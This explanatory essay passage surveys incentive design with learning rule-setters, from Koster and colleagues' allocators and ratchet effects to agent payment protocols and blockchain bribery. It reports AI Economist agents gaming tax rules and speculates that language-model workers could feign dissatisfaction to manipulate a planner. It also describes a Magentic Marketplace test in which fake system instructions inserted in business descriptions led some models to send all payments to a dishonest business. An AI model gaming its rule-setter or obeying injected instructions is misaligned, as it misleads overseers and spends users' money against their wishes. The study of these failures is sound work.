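Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, studied a fund that players can exhaust, unlike the voting game, where a bad round has no effect on the amount available in the next. The fund starts at its maximum of 200 units. In every round, an allocator distributes units among four players, who each keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent. When the allocator hands out everything, players must keep no more than 29 per cent on average for the fund to last indefinitely.

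The three baselines came from one formula. With R units in the fund, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's share of all units returned in the last round)

Setting w to 1 gives equal shares, 0 gives proportional shares, and 0.5 gives a mixture. Koster and colleagues again trained the learned allocator on simulated players, but this time they gave it a memory and trained it to maximise the total that players kept over the game, without using votes.

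Forty groups played under each allocator for 40 rounds, without knowing in advance how many there would be:

| | Games in which the fund lasted | Players still receiving units at the end | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| **Mixed** | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| **Proportional** | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| **Learned** | 65% | All four in more than half of these games | Just over 0.2 |

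A Gini coefficient of 0 means that all players earned the same. The coefficient was low under the equal and mixed rules largely because nobody earned much. Under the learned allocator, players kept about 150 per cent more in total than under proportional shares, the best baseline. The fund did not last significantly longer, but more players continued to take part.

Under proportional shares, a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and are excluded permanently. The learned allocator also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It divided units more equally when the fund was full and was stricter when the fund ran low.

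#### A simpler version

Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule that they could explain to players. They kept the baseline formula but let w depend on the size of the fund:

w = (R/200)²²

An exponent of 22, which worked best with simulated players, makes the rule almost purely proportional until the fund is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets 50 units if the fund holds 200, about 15 if it holds 190, 4 at 180 and almost nothing at 150. Excluded players therefore get back in only when the fund is large enough to give them a useful amount.

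In a second experiment, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned allocator, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the allocator on a larger set of human games and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more under the retrained allocator, but the simple rule still led to less inequality.

Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the learned allocator, and were more willing to play under it again. These ratings may partly reflect the explanation players received, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players under the learned allocator only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. Each group also rated only the allocator it had just played under, so nobody chose between the two.

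Unlike in most commons, people in this game cannot take the resource freely. Koster and colleagues also caution that all participants came from the UK and the US, and that the same principles may not work in more complex settings. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies one such setting, in which each player is also a local pool and exchanges resources with its neighbours.

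### What winning a vote can justify

Designers who train a planner on votes do not have to decide how much equality is worth, but they still choose who votes, what they vote on, and which rival rules the planner's rule is compared with. Koster and colleagues present the choice of rivals as one of the ways people stay in control of the process. That choice also limits what a win shows, since a rule that beats equal shares may lose to relative shares.

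Choosing rules by vote can also leave a minority badly off. Suppose a new rule gives three players an extra round's worth of coins over the whole game and takes five rounds' worth from the fourth. The rule would win about 60 per cent of the vote under the voting formula. It would win the same share if the fourth player lost ten rounds' worth, because that player has only one vote to withdraw.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective. They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged are in the majority. The richest player also had some protection because they could stop contributing and make everyone poorer, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection.

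It is also unclear how well voters understood the rules. In the voting study, they had to work out each rule from the payouts they saw, and Koster and colleagues do not know whether a verbal explanation would have changed their votes. In a questionnaire, players called the learned rule more transparent and predictable than equal shares. This is hard to believe, since the learned rule is a neural network and equal shares only requires dividing by four. The best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would make them personally better off. The votes are therefore good evidence of what people found profitable, but weaker evidence of what they considered fair.

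The stakes were low as well. A session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8, and the vote affected only four rounds. People might choose differently if a rule governed their income for years. The common-pool study partly addressed the short length of the games by having groups play three in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained allocator and fell under proportional shares. But this test measured earnings, not whether a rule would stay popular.

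In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name Democratic AI. They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. It also needs political leaders, organised groups that represent different interests, and public debate in which people may change their minds. They fear the label could make rule by experts look democratic and shift power to the companies that own the data and computers.

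Koster and colleagues say in their paper that they do not advocate "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives would then accept or reject. This answers the worry about who makes the final decision, but not the objection about debate. Their planner treats preferences as something to predict and satisfy, and the game gave players no way to discuss the two rules or propose a third.

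## How agents exploit a rule-setter that learns

Zheng and colleagues found that the agents in the AI Economist lowered their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next, under both the learned taxes and the Saez formula.

Suppose a tax takes 60 per cent of the first 10 coins an agent earns in a period and 20 per cent of the rest. An agent that earns 20 coins in each of two periods pays 8 each time, or 16 in total. If it alternates, earning 40 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays only 12, because the 60 per cent rate applies to 10 of its coins instead of 20. With the two rates reversed, an agent with steady earnings still pays 16, but one that alternates pays 20. Alternating lowers the tax only where the rate falls as income rises. If four agents share the revenue equally, the one that alternates gains 3 coins, partly at the expense of the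 others, who lose 1 each.

Zheng and colleagues say their planner "remains effective" despite the gaming. Its 16 per cent lead over the Saez formula partly supports this, but the agents gamed the Saez taxes too, so the lead doesn't show how much the gaming reduced the planner's performance. As an example of the gaming, they plot the most skilled agent's income in one episode and calculate that it would have owed more tax on a steady income. Income can also swing because an agent gathers materials in one period and builds in the next. A comparison with untaxed agents would help separate this cause from tax avoidance.

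Agents that alternate between high and low incomes exploit a gap in the tax rule. Agents can also give the rule-setter false information, by hiding income or, as DRIVE's agents could, by sending false replies. They can also change their real behaviour so that the rule-setter learns a rule that suits them. A better rule closes gaps and better measurement exposes false reports, but neither stops an agent from working less to make its job look harder.

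### Working less to keep the quota low

Economists first studied this behaviour in centrally planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that does well this year gets a harder target next year, which gives its manager a reason to hold back, and this is called the ratchet effect.

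Suppose a worker earns 1 for each unit above a quota and loses 1 for each unit below it. The worker can make up to 10 units a year, and every unit above 5 costs 0.5 in effort. The quota is 5 in the first year, and the planner then sets the second year's quota equal to the first year's output:

| | Output | Bonuses | Cost of effort | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full effort in both years** | 10, 10 | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 |
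| **Holds back in the first year** | 5, 10 | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Full effort, quota stays at 5** | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the quota follows output, the bonuses total 5 no matter how much the worker produces in the first year, so the worker earns nothing for extra effort that year.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analysed what a planner should do if it cannot promise to keep its incentive scheme unchanged. In the model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner sets a bonus, sees how much the firm produces, and sets a new bonus for the second period. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its productivity.

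The planner can encourage productive firms to reveal themselves by offering a higher bonus per unit in the first period. Freixas and colleagues show that it may choose a first-period scheme that would be too generous if there were no second period. The ratchet effect therefore leaves the planner worse off even when no firm hides its productivity. Freixas and colleagues expect similar effects in taxation and in delegation within firms, since in any long relationship the party that sets the terms learns about the other.

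Agents sometimes have the opposite incentive and try to look better than they are. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a principal that decides when to give up on a project while an agent can inflate its performance at a cost. In this model, very precise monitoring can make it harder for the principal to learn because it encourages the agent to inflate more, so some noise in the measurements may help. If the agent is extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful.

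### Refusing a good price

A seller that learns prices from a buyer's decisions has much the same problem. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied it in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, with online advertising in mind. Many advertising auctions have only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price determines what the bidder pays, and the same bidder may return thousands of times a day.

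A buyer values each of two items at 10, and the seller asks 6 for the first. If the buyer accepts, the seller asks 6 for the second as well. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that 6 was too high and asks 1 for the second.

| | First round | Second round | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts both times** | Pays 6 | Pays 6 | 8 | 12 |
| **Refuses the first price** | Pays nothing | Pays 1 | 9 | 1 |

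A buyer who refuses gives up a gain of 4 in the first round for an extra 5 in the second. A buyer who values second-round gains at less than 80 per cent of first-round gains would accept.

An ordinary no-regret guarantee does not protect the seller, because it takes the buyer's decisions as given. If the buyer refuses everything above 1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 1, and the seller has no regret. Amin and colleagues call the guarantee "fairly useless" here. They instead compare the seller's revenue with what it could have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price.

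Amin and colleagues found that, by this stricter standard, learning works only against impatient buyers. They proved that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer makes the seller lose at least H/12, where H is the sum of the weights the buyer gives to the rounds. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, H is about 100 however long the game lasts. If the buyer cares equally about all T rounds, H equals T, so the seller loses at least T/12, and the loss never becomes a negligible share of revenue.

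The seller could still quickly learn what the buyer is willing to pay if it picked prices at random, regardless of the buyer's responses, because the buyer would then have no reason to lie. But a patient buyer tells the truth only as long as the seller does not use those responses to set later prices.

Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that advertisers in real search auctions behaved strategically and reduced the seller's revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) discusses how bidders can get lower minimum prices when the seller learns from their bids.

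### Leading a learner into a trap

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a player can gain in a repeated game if it knows that its opponent uses a no-regret algorithm. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a fixed, possibly randomized strategy and letting the opponent choose its best reply. This value is never less than the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often more. Under mild conditions, the player can come arbitrarily close to it against any no-regret learner.

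It can do even better against a mean-based learner, which nearly always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Several standard algorithms are of this type, including multiplicative weights. Here is a version of the example Deng and colleagues use, with the strategist's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

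The strategist wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a fixed strategy earns it at most 0 on average. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner switches to Middle. If it plays Bottom less than half the time, it loses on average when the learner plays Right.

Suppose instead that the strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner plays Left and records that Middle would have lost 500. After the strategist changes to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within about 50 rounds and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the better reply, but its total needs the rest of the game to recover from the earlier loss. The strategist gets 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

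The learner ends up with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no regret. But if it had played Middle in the rounds in which it played Right, it would have gained 450. An algorithm has no *swap* regret if, for each action it used, no other action would have done much better in the same rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that a strategist cannot get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against such a learner. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if it has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

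*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best play against a mean-based learner is computationally hard in general. This gives a rule-setter only limited protection, because an agent can still profit from a simple plan like the one above.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

The user of a learning agent can manipulate others even if the agent itself never plans ahead. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who tell their agents what to aim for and then leave them to play a repeated game. They found that users often gain by lying to their own agents about what they want.

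In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make. Each firm's agent learns how much to produce, based on the cost that the firm reports to it:

| Reported costs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report 1/2 (the truth)** | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| **Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2** | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
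| **Both report 2/5** | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.60 |

An agent told that its costs are low produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1 gains more from its rival's cut in output than it loses by overproducing. When both firms choose their reports strategically, the outcome is the one in the last row. Their lies create a new social dilemma between them, although customers benefit from the lower price.

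Misreporting can also help both users. In another of the paper's examples, one user has a dominant strategy and gets 2 when both report truthfully. If that user tells its agent that a different action has a very high payoff, the user can get close to 3, and the other user gains too. Kolumbus and Nisan also report, from a companion paper, that users have reason to misreport their values to learning agents that bid for them in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in such an auction do best by bidding honestly. A mechanism that makes honesty the best policy for its direct participants may therefore not do so for the people they represent.

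A planner that estimates preferences from behaviour is vulnerable to the same trick. In the earlier example based on Ratliff and Fiez's planner, an agent's cost of cleaning for x hours was θx²/2, with θ equal to 2, and the planner had to pay 4 per hour to get 2 hours of work. If the owner tells the agent that θ is 4, the agent will work 2 hours only for 8 per hour. The planner's estimates still converge and it still reaches its target, but the owner's gain rises from 4 to 12. The agent responds to current pay as the planner's theory assumes, so the planner correctly learns the θ that the agent acts on, which is not the true one.

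### Why planners look safer in experiments

In most experiments with learning planners, the agents could not exploit the planner on purpose. In the experiments of Baumann and colleagues and those with MetaGrad, only the planner accounts for what the other side will learn. The agents treat its rewards as part of the environment and try to earn as much as they can under the current rule. If an agent sacrificed reward now to get a better rule hundreds of episodes later, its learning algorithm would count the loss but not the later gain.

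The AI Economist is a partial exception. Its planner responds to the state of the economy within each episode, so an agent could learn that its behaviour in one period affects its taxes in the next. But the agents experience the planner's learning only as a changing environment. They learned to game the taxes because doing so increased their reward within an episode. The experiment doesn't show what agents would do if they were also rewarded for influencing the planner's training.

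Language models can work out such effects by reasoning, without trial and error. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, dissatisfaction lowers the welfare score, so a worker could claim to be dissatisfied until the planner cut its rate. Good results with workers that answer in character are therefore weak evidence that the planner would do well if workers answered strategically.

### What the defences cost

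If a rule-setter **commits to a fixed rule**, agents have nothing to gain by influencing what it learns. In the quota example, a fixed quota raises output from 15 to 20 units and bonuses from 5 to 10, so it benefits the planner only if a unit is worth more than 1. The planner must also resist raising the quota after seeing what the worker can do. A fixed rule also cannot improve. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of a firm that installs new equipment when neither managers nor workers yet know what a reasonable work standard is, so it would be wasteful to ignore what they learn later.

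A less rigid option is to commit to a procedure for revising the rule. Freixas and colleagues cite Holmström's finding that the revision procedure in a Soviet incentive scheme generally did better than fixed targets, provided the planner kept to it. Such a commitment may be more credible when the planner deals with many agents. In the model in *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a principal that exploits one agent after learning its true costs risks losing information from the others, which gives it a reason to keep its promise.

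**Slow updates** force an agent to keep pretending for longer. If the seller in the pricing example cut its price only from 6 to 5 after a refusal, the buyer would do better to accept both times. But over 100 rounds, a patient buyer could refuse five times, bring the price down to 1, and gain 855 instead of 400. Amin and colleagues' algorithm for a buyer with a fixed value therefore cuts the price by only about 0.1 per cent per refusal in a game of a million rounds. Even if the buyer discounts each round by 1 per cent, their formula guarantees only that the seller loses at most about 40 per cent of its possible revenue in that game. With 100 million rounds, the limit falls to about 4 per cent.

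They propose another algorithm for buyers whose values vary. It tries every price for a set number of rounds, regardless of the responses, before choosing one. With longer trials, the buyer loses more by lying, but the seller also spends more time charging the wrong price. The tax years in Karten and colleagues' simulation have a similar drawback, because a bad tax stays in place until the year ends.

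A seller can avoid the problem by setting each buyer's price using only other buyers' decisions. No buyer can then lower its own price by refusing to buy. This works poorly if buyers differ a lot, and it fails if one owner controls several of them.

In the tax example, averaging income over two periods removes the tax advantage of uneven earnings. An agent that earns 40 and then 0 would owe tax on two incomes of 20, or 16 coins in total, the same as an agent with steady earnings. But the planner has to keep records and settle taxes later, so an agent with one bad period may wait for a refund. Agents could also shift income between averaging windows. A tax rate that never falls as income rises would also remove the incentive to shift income, but it might rule out the schedule that best serves the planner's objective.

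**Audits** help against false reports. Suppose an agent can save 4 coins by hiding income, and the planner checks one report in ten. The planner must then fine a cheat more than 36 coins, on top of the unpaid tax, for cheating to lose money on average. The agent may not own that much, and checking more often costs more. An audit also finds nothing wrong with a worker that really did produce only 5 units, or with an agent that faithfully pursues a false goal.

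**Competition** in the labour market nearly eliminated ratchet effects in an experiment with people, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*). Without competition, the effects were substantial. A single planner that sets the rules for everyone loses this protection.

Developers can also **train a planner against strategic agents** that know how it updates and receive rewards over many updates. This requires much longer training, and the planner learns to resist only the tactics those agents find. The best attack can be hard to compute, so failing to find an attack in training is weak evidence that none exists.

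Algorithms with a proven limit on exploitation offer firmer protection. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) designs such algorithms for bidders who face a strategic auctioneer. For games in general, a rule-setter could use an algorithm with no swap regret, which would have prevented the exploitation in Deng and colleagues' example. This limits what an agent can gain by manipulating the rule-setter, but the agent still has an incentive to try because it could still get its Stackelberg value.

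## Who sets, funds and enforces incentives among deployed AI agents

In most experiments so far, one program ran the game, had access to every action and transferred the payments. When AI agents spend real money, the agent's developer, the seller, the banks and the card networks share these powers, and each has its own interests.

### A simulated market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft with language-model agents on both sides. Each customer has an agent that looks for a restaurant or a contractor, and each business has an agent that answers questions and makes offers. Every search, message and payment passes through a central server. They ran the market at two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

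A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. A deal has value only if it includes everything on the list, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete offer at $18 leaves the customer with a gain of $40 − $18 = $22. A restaurant that charges $15 but has no parking leaves the customer with a loss of $15. Welfare in this experiment is the sum of the customers' gains and excludes what the businesses earn.

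GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare when the server gave each agent the three best matches. When the agents had to search for themselves, most of the commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the extras.

Returning 100 search results instead of 3 reduced welfare in the larger restaurant market by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not reliably lead to better deals.

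#### The first offer usually wins

The models chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues say that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was 4.5-fold in their mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

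These percentages do not measure how much customers lost, because a customer who takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing. But the bias may help explain why longer lists reduced welfare. An agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

The bias also creates an incentive that isn't in the rules, because a business may gain more by answering faster than by cutting its price. Whoever controls the order of messages can also influence who gets the sale. A marketplace could collect offers until a deadline and deliver them together. This might work, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini showed almost no preference for the first business in a list of search results.

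#### Businesses that lie

In another test, a business could use its description to invent awards or reviews, give false warnings of food poisoning at its competitors, or insert a fake system instruction to choose it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly did too, although the false warnings had some effect on Gemini. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all payments to the dishonest business.

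All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But dishonest businesses could not adjust their tactics after a failure. Customers could not learn from bad experiences either, and the market had no refunds or reviews.

### Payments within signed limits

Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, is meant to stop an agent from buying something its user never authorised. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any language-model agent in a transaction as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to carry out the checks. If the user is away, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

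1. The agent drafts limits for the purchase. The user approves them on a trusted screen that no language model may operate.
2. The merchant prepares an order and signs it digitally.
3. The agent approves this order with its own digital signature.
4. The company that provides the user's payment details checks the payment against the limits and releases a credential for it.
5. The merchant checks the order against the limits, and its payment processor confirms that the credential covers this order.

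The agent may not use the same limits for a second order unless it has proof that the first was rejected.

These checks cannot make the agent shop well. Suppose a user allows up to $150 for a pair of headphones, and the agent accepts the first offer, at $149, just before another shop offers the same pair for $110. The purchase passes every check because it is within the limits. Huang and colleagues' theorem about incomplete contracts describes the same difficulty.

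AP2's signed records help in a dispute because they show what the user approved and what each company saw. But AP2 does not specify how to resolve the dispute or who bears the loss. Quartz (2026) reported in June that banks were especially concerned about who would be responsible for fraud when an agent uses a cardholder's account.

AP2 also leaves product catalogues to separate shopping protocols, so it does not determine which offers an agent sees. According to AP2's website, Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

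### What OpenAI controls

OpenAI's first shopping service, Instant Checkout, let people buy products inside ChatGPT from late 2025. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Stripe was the first payment processor to support the protocol's payment tokens. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI set a maximum amount and an expiry time for each payment, based on what the user had chosen. The merchant could decline the order, and its own payment processor handled the payment.

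The Agentic Commerce Protocol is open source, and its website invites businesses to use it with any agent or payment processor. Even so, few merchants joined OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Quartz attributes this partly to OpenAI's 4 per cent fee on each sale. OpenAI closed the service in March 2026.

Its successor is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says it is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. The agent finds the products, and the user reviews the order and approves it with a fingerprint or similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one.

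The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that merchants keep control of prices and returns, while banks and card networks still assess each payment. Users keep their card's protections in eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases so far, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

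OpenAI has more power over which merchants users find. It ranks the merchants in ChatGPT's shopping results and expects to tailor these rankings further to each user. Its *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, let it remove listings or restrict merchants "for any reason". Its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* require merchants that submit product data to follow a specification that OpenAI may change.

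PPC Land (2026) reported in June that merchants could now use the same product data for paid advertising in ChatGPT. They can therefore pay OpenAI for visibility even though it takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

Merchants can also refuse to deal with agents. Engadget names Amazon, Delta and United Airlines among the companies that bar agents from making purchases. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) notes that other merchants may block legitimate agents by accident, because their fraud systems mistake them for attackers.

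The three systems answer the five questions differently:

| | Magentic Marketplace | AP2 | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rule?** | The researchers | Google and its partners write the protocol, and users set limits | OpenAI sets rankings and listing rules, and merchants set prices |
| **Who funds it?** | Customers, with simulated money | The buyer | The buyer |
| **Who observes behaviour?** | The central server | The merchant and the payment companies | The user, the merchant, the bank and the card network |
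| **Who enforces it?** | The central server | The merchant and the payment companies, by refusing an order or payment | The same parties, by refusing a purchase, and the card's dispute process afterwards |
| **Who may change it?** | The researchers | The FIDO Alliance | OpenAI, for rankings and listings |

The user's approval is an important safeguard in ChatGPT Wallet, but it may not last. OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, product category or time period. An agent could then overpay while staying within those limits, as in the headphones example.

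### A bribe that costs nothing

Agents can also trade without a company in the middle by using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically under agreed conditions. But the program cannot detect whether a parcel has arrived, so somebody has to report this. One solution is to have many people vote on whether it arrived, and to reward those who vote with the majority. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too.

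*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how an outsider could corrupt such a vote for free. Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a parcel arrived, and it did not. Voters get 10 if they side with the majority and nothing otherwise. The seller, who has no vote, promises 11 to everyone who votes yes, but only if the majority votes no:

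| | Majority votes no | Majority votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote no** | 10 | 0 |
| **Vote yes, without the promise** | 0 | 10 |
| **Vote yes, with the promise** | 11 | 10 |

Voting yes now pays more whichever side wins, except when the other 100 voters are evenly split, in which case either vote pays 10. Selfish voters therefore all vote yes, the lie wins, and the seller owes nothing.

This is an unpaid promise of the kind Monderer and Tennenholtz studied, and it costs nothing because a unanimous lie was already an equilibrium. The bribe works even on people who are sure it will fail, because they expect to collect the 11.

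A post by the Ethereum Foundation (2016) traces an earlier version of the idea to 2014. In that version, the briber changes the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma but owes 6 when the bribe succeeds. The seller pays nothing because its promise applies only if it loses.

The seller still needs enough money to make the promise believable. If the lie narrowly loses, 50 people have voted yes and the seller owes them 550. The seller can lock this sum in a smart contract and get it back when the lie wins. Automatic enforcement helps strangers trust each other's promises, including a briber's.

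#### Making the bribe more expensive

Voters could be required to pay a deposit, and those on the losing side would forfeit more of it the closer the vote, up to the full amount. With a deposit of 1,000, someone who votes yes when yes narrowly loses would forfeit almost 1,000 and miss the reward of 10. The seller would then have to promise just over 1,010 per person and have more than 50,500 available instead of 550. A successful attack would still cost nothing, but fewer attackers could afford to make the promise.

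Voters in each round could also decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that an attacker would, in theory, have to corrupt every later round too. But Buterin points out that if the attacker pays enough to corrupt one distant round, voters in all earlier rounds will expect this and have reason to cooperate with the attacker.

Voters could also agree that 40 of them will take the bribe while the other 61 vote for the truth and win. The group would collect both the normal rewards and the seller's money. But each of the 61 could gain 1 by taking the bribe too, and if enough do, the lie wins and nobody gets the 11.

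Buterin argues that Bitcoin has a similar weakness. Its miners, who maintain the record of payments, earned 25 bitcoins for extending the version that prevailed. An attacker could promise to pay miners 25.01 bitcoins for extending a rival version, but only if that version lost. Bitcoin has survived anyway, and Buterin suggests that enough people may act altruistically to make attackers doubt they would succeed. Agents that only maximise their own payoff, as most models did in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, would offer less protection.

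Outsiders can already automate bribes on a blockchain. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, whose votes help decide which transactions count. One contract pays validators to leave, which increases the attacker's share of those that remain. The best bribe would be 9.23 ether, or about $34,225, per validator, according to the paper's calculations. The attack requires no personal trust between the briber and the validators.

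### Who should make the rules

The case for platform control is that a single operator can see problems and fix them quickly. It could deliver businesses' offers together so that they don't compete on response time, and it could add refunds or ban dishonest sellers.

But the operator may run the market for its own benefit, like the profit-maximising broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example. A platform that sells advertising might also favour the sellers that pay the most, even if their offers are worse for users.

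Defenders of platforms can reply that merchants will leave if the terms are bad, and the failure of Instant Checkout supports this. A large airline can refuse to deal with agents, but a small shop has less choice when, according to OpenAI, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Competition between platforms protects such a shop only if its customers also use other platforms.

**Public regulation** could protect small sellers and people outside the deal. For example, if pricing agents learn to punish one another's price cuts, neither the firms nor a platform that earns a share of sales has much reason to stop them.

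The usual objection is that legislation is too slow. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, closed it and launched ChatGPT Wallet in little more than a year, so a law written for the first service would already be out of date. Legislators could instead regulate functions that any such service needs. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), distinguish three:

- **Attribution** links an agent's actions to the agent, its user or another responsible party.
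- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with other agents, people and online services.
- **Response** detects harmful actions and remedies them.

A law could require every payment service to identify who authorised an agent and to offer a way to recover money, whatever protocol it uses. AP2's signed limits already help with attribution, and card disputes are one way to recover money. Such a law would go out of date more slowly, but regulators would still have to judge whether each new service complied, and Coase's warning that officials are fallible applies to those judgments too.

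**Contracts without a central operator** avoid the platform's fees and its power to exclude sellers, but they don't make bargaining power equal. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain. Competition can help, because an agent with several potential partners can reject a bad offer, but it does little for a customer whose agent takes the first offer.

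Enforcement is the other weakness. A smart contract can reliably transfer money that the parties have already deposited, so it suits deals whose result a computer can verify, such as swapping digital assets. If the deal involves a parcel or a meal, the contract depends on someone to report the result, and that person may take bribes. Larger deposits reduce this risk but exclude agents whose owners cannot afford them.

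Supporters of **deliberately designed markets** want to test the rules before agents trade under them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examine the benefits and risks of different designs. Bansal and colleagues argue for simulating the whole market, because parts that work well separately can fail in combination. For example, several of their agents did well when they received three good matches, but much worse when they had to search through a hundred results.

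A designed market can still serve some people at the expense of others. Bansal and colleagues' measure of welfare counts only the customers' gains, so a rule that cut every price by $5 without changing who bought what would raise it by $5 per successful purchase, although the businesses would lose the same amount. Designers could count both sides' gains or, like Koster and colleagues, let the people affected vote on the rules. But in a market with three times as many businesses as customers, a vote might favour the businesses.

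A design that works in a simulation may also fail once sellers adapt to it. For example, if a marketplace holds all offers until a deadline, one owner could register ten businesses and submit ten offers. Bansal and colleagues suggest simulating markets over time, with agents that learn from past results and attackers that coordinate. Even then, someone needs the authority to impose the design. For agents that shop in ChatGPT, OpenAI currently holds much of that authority.
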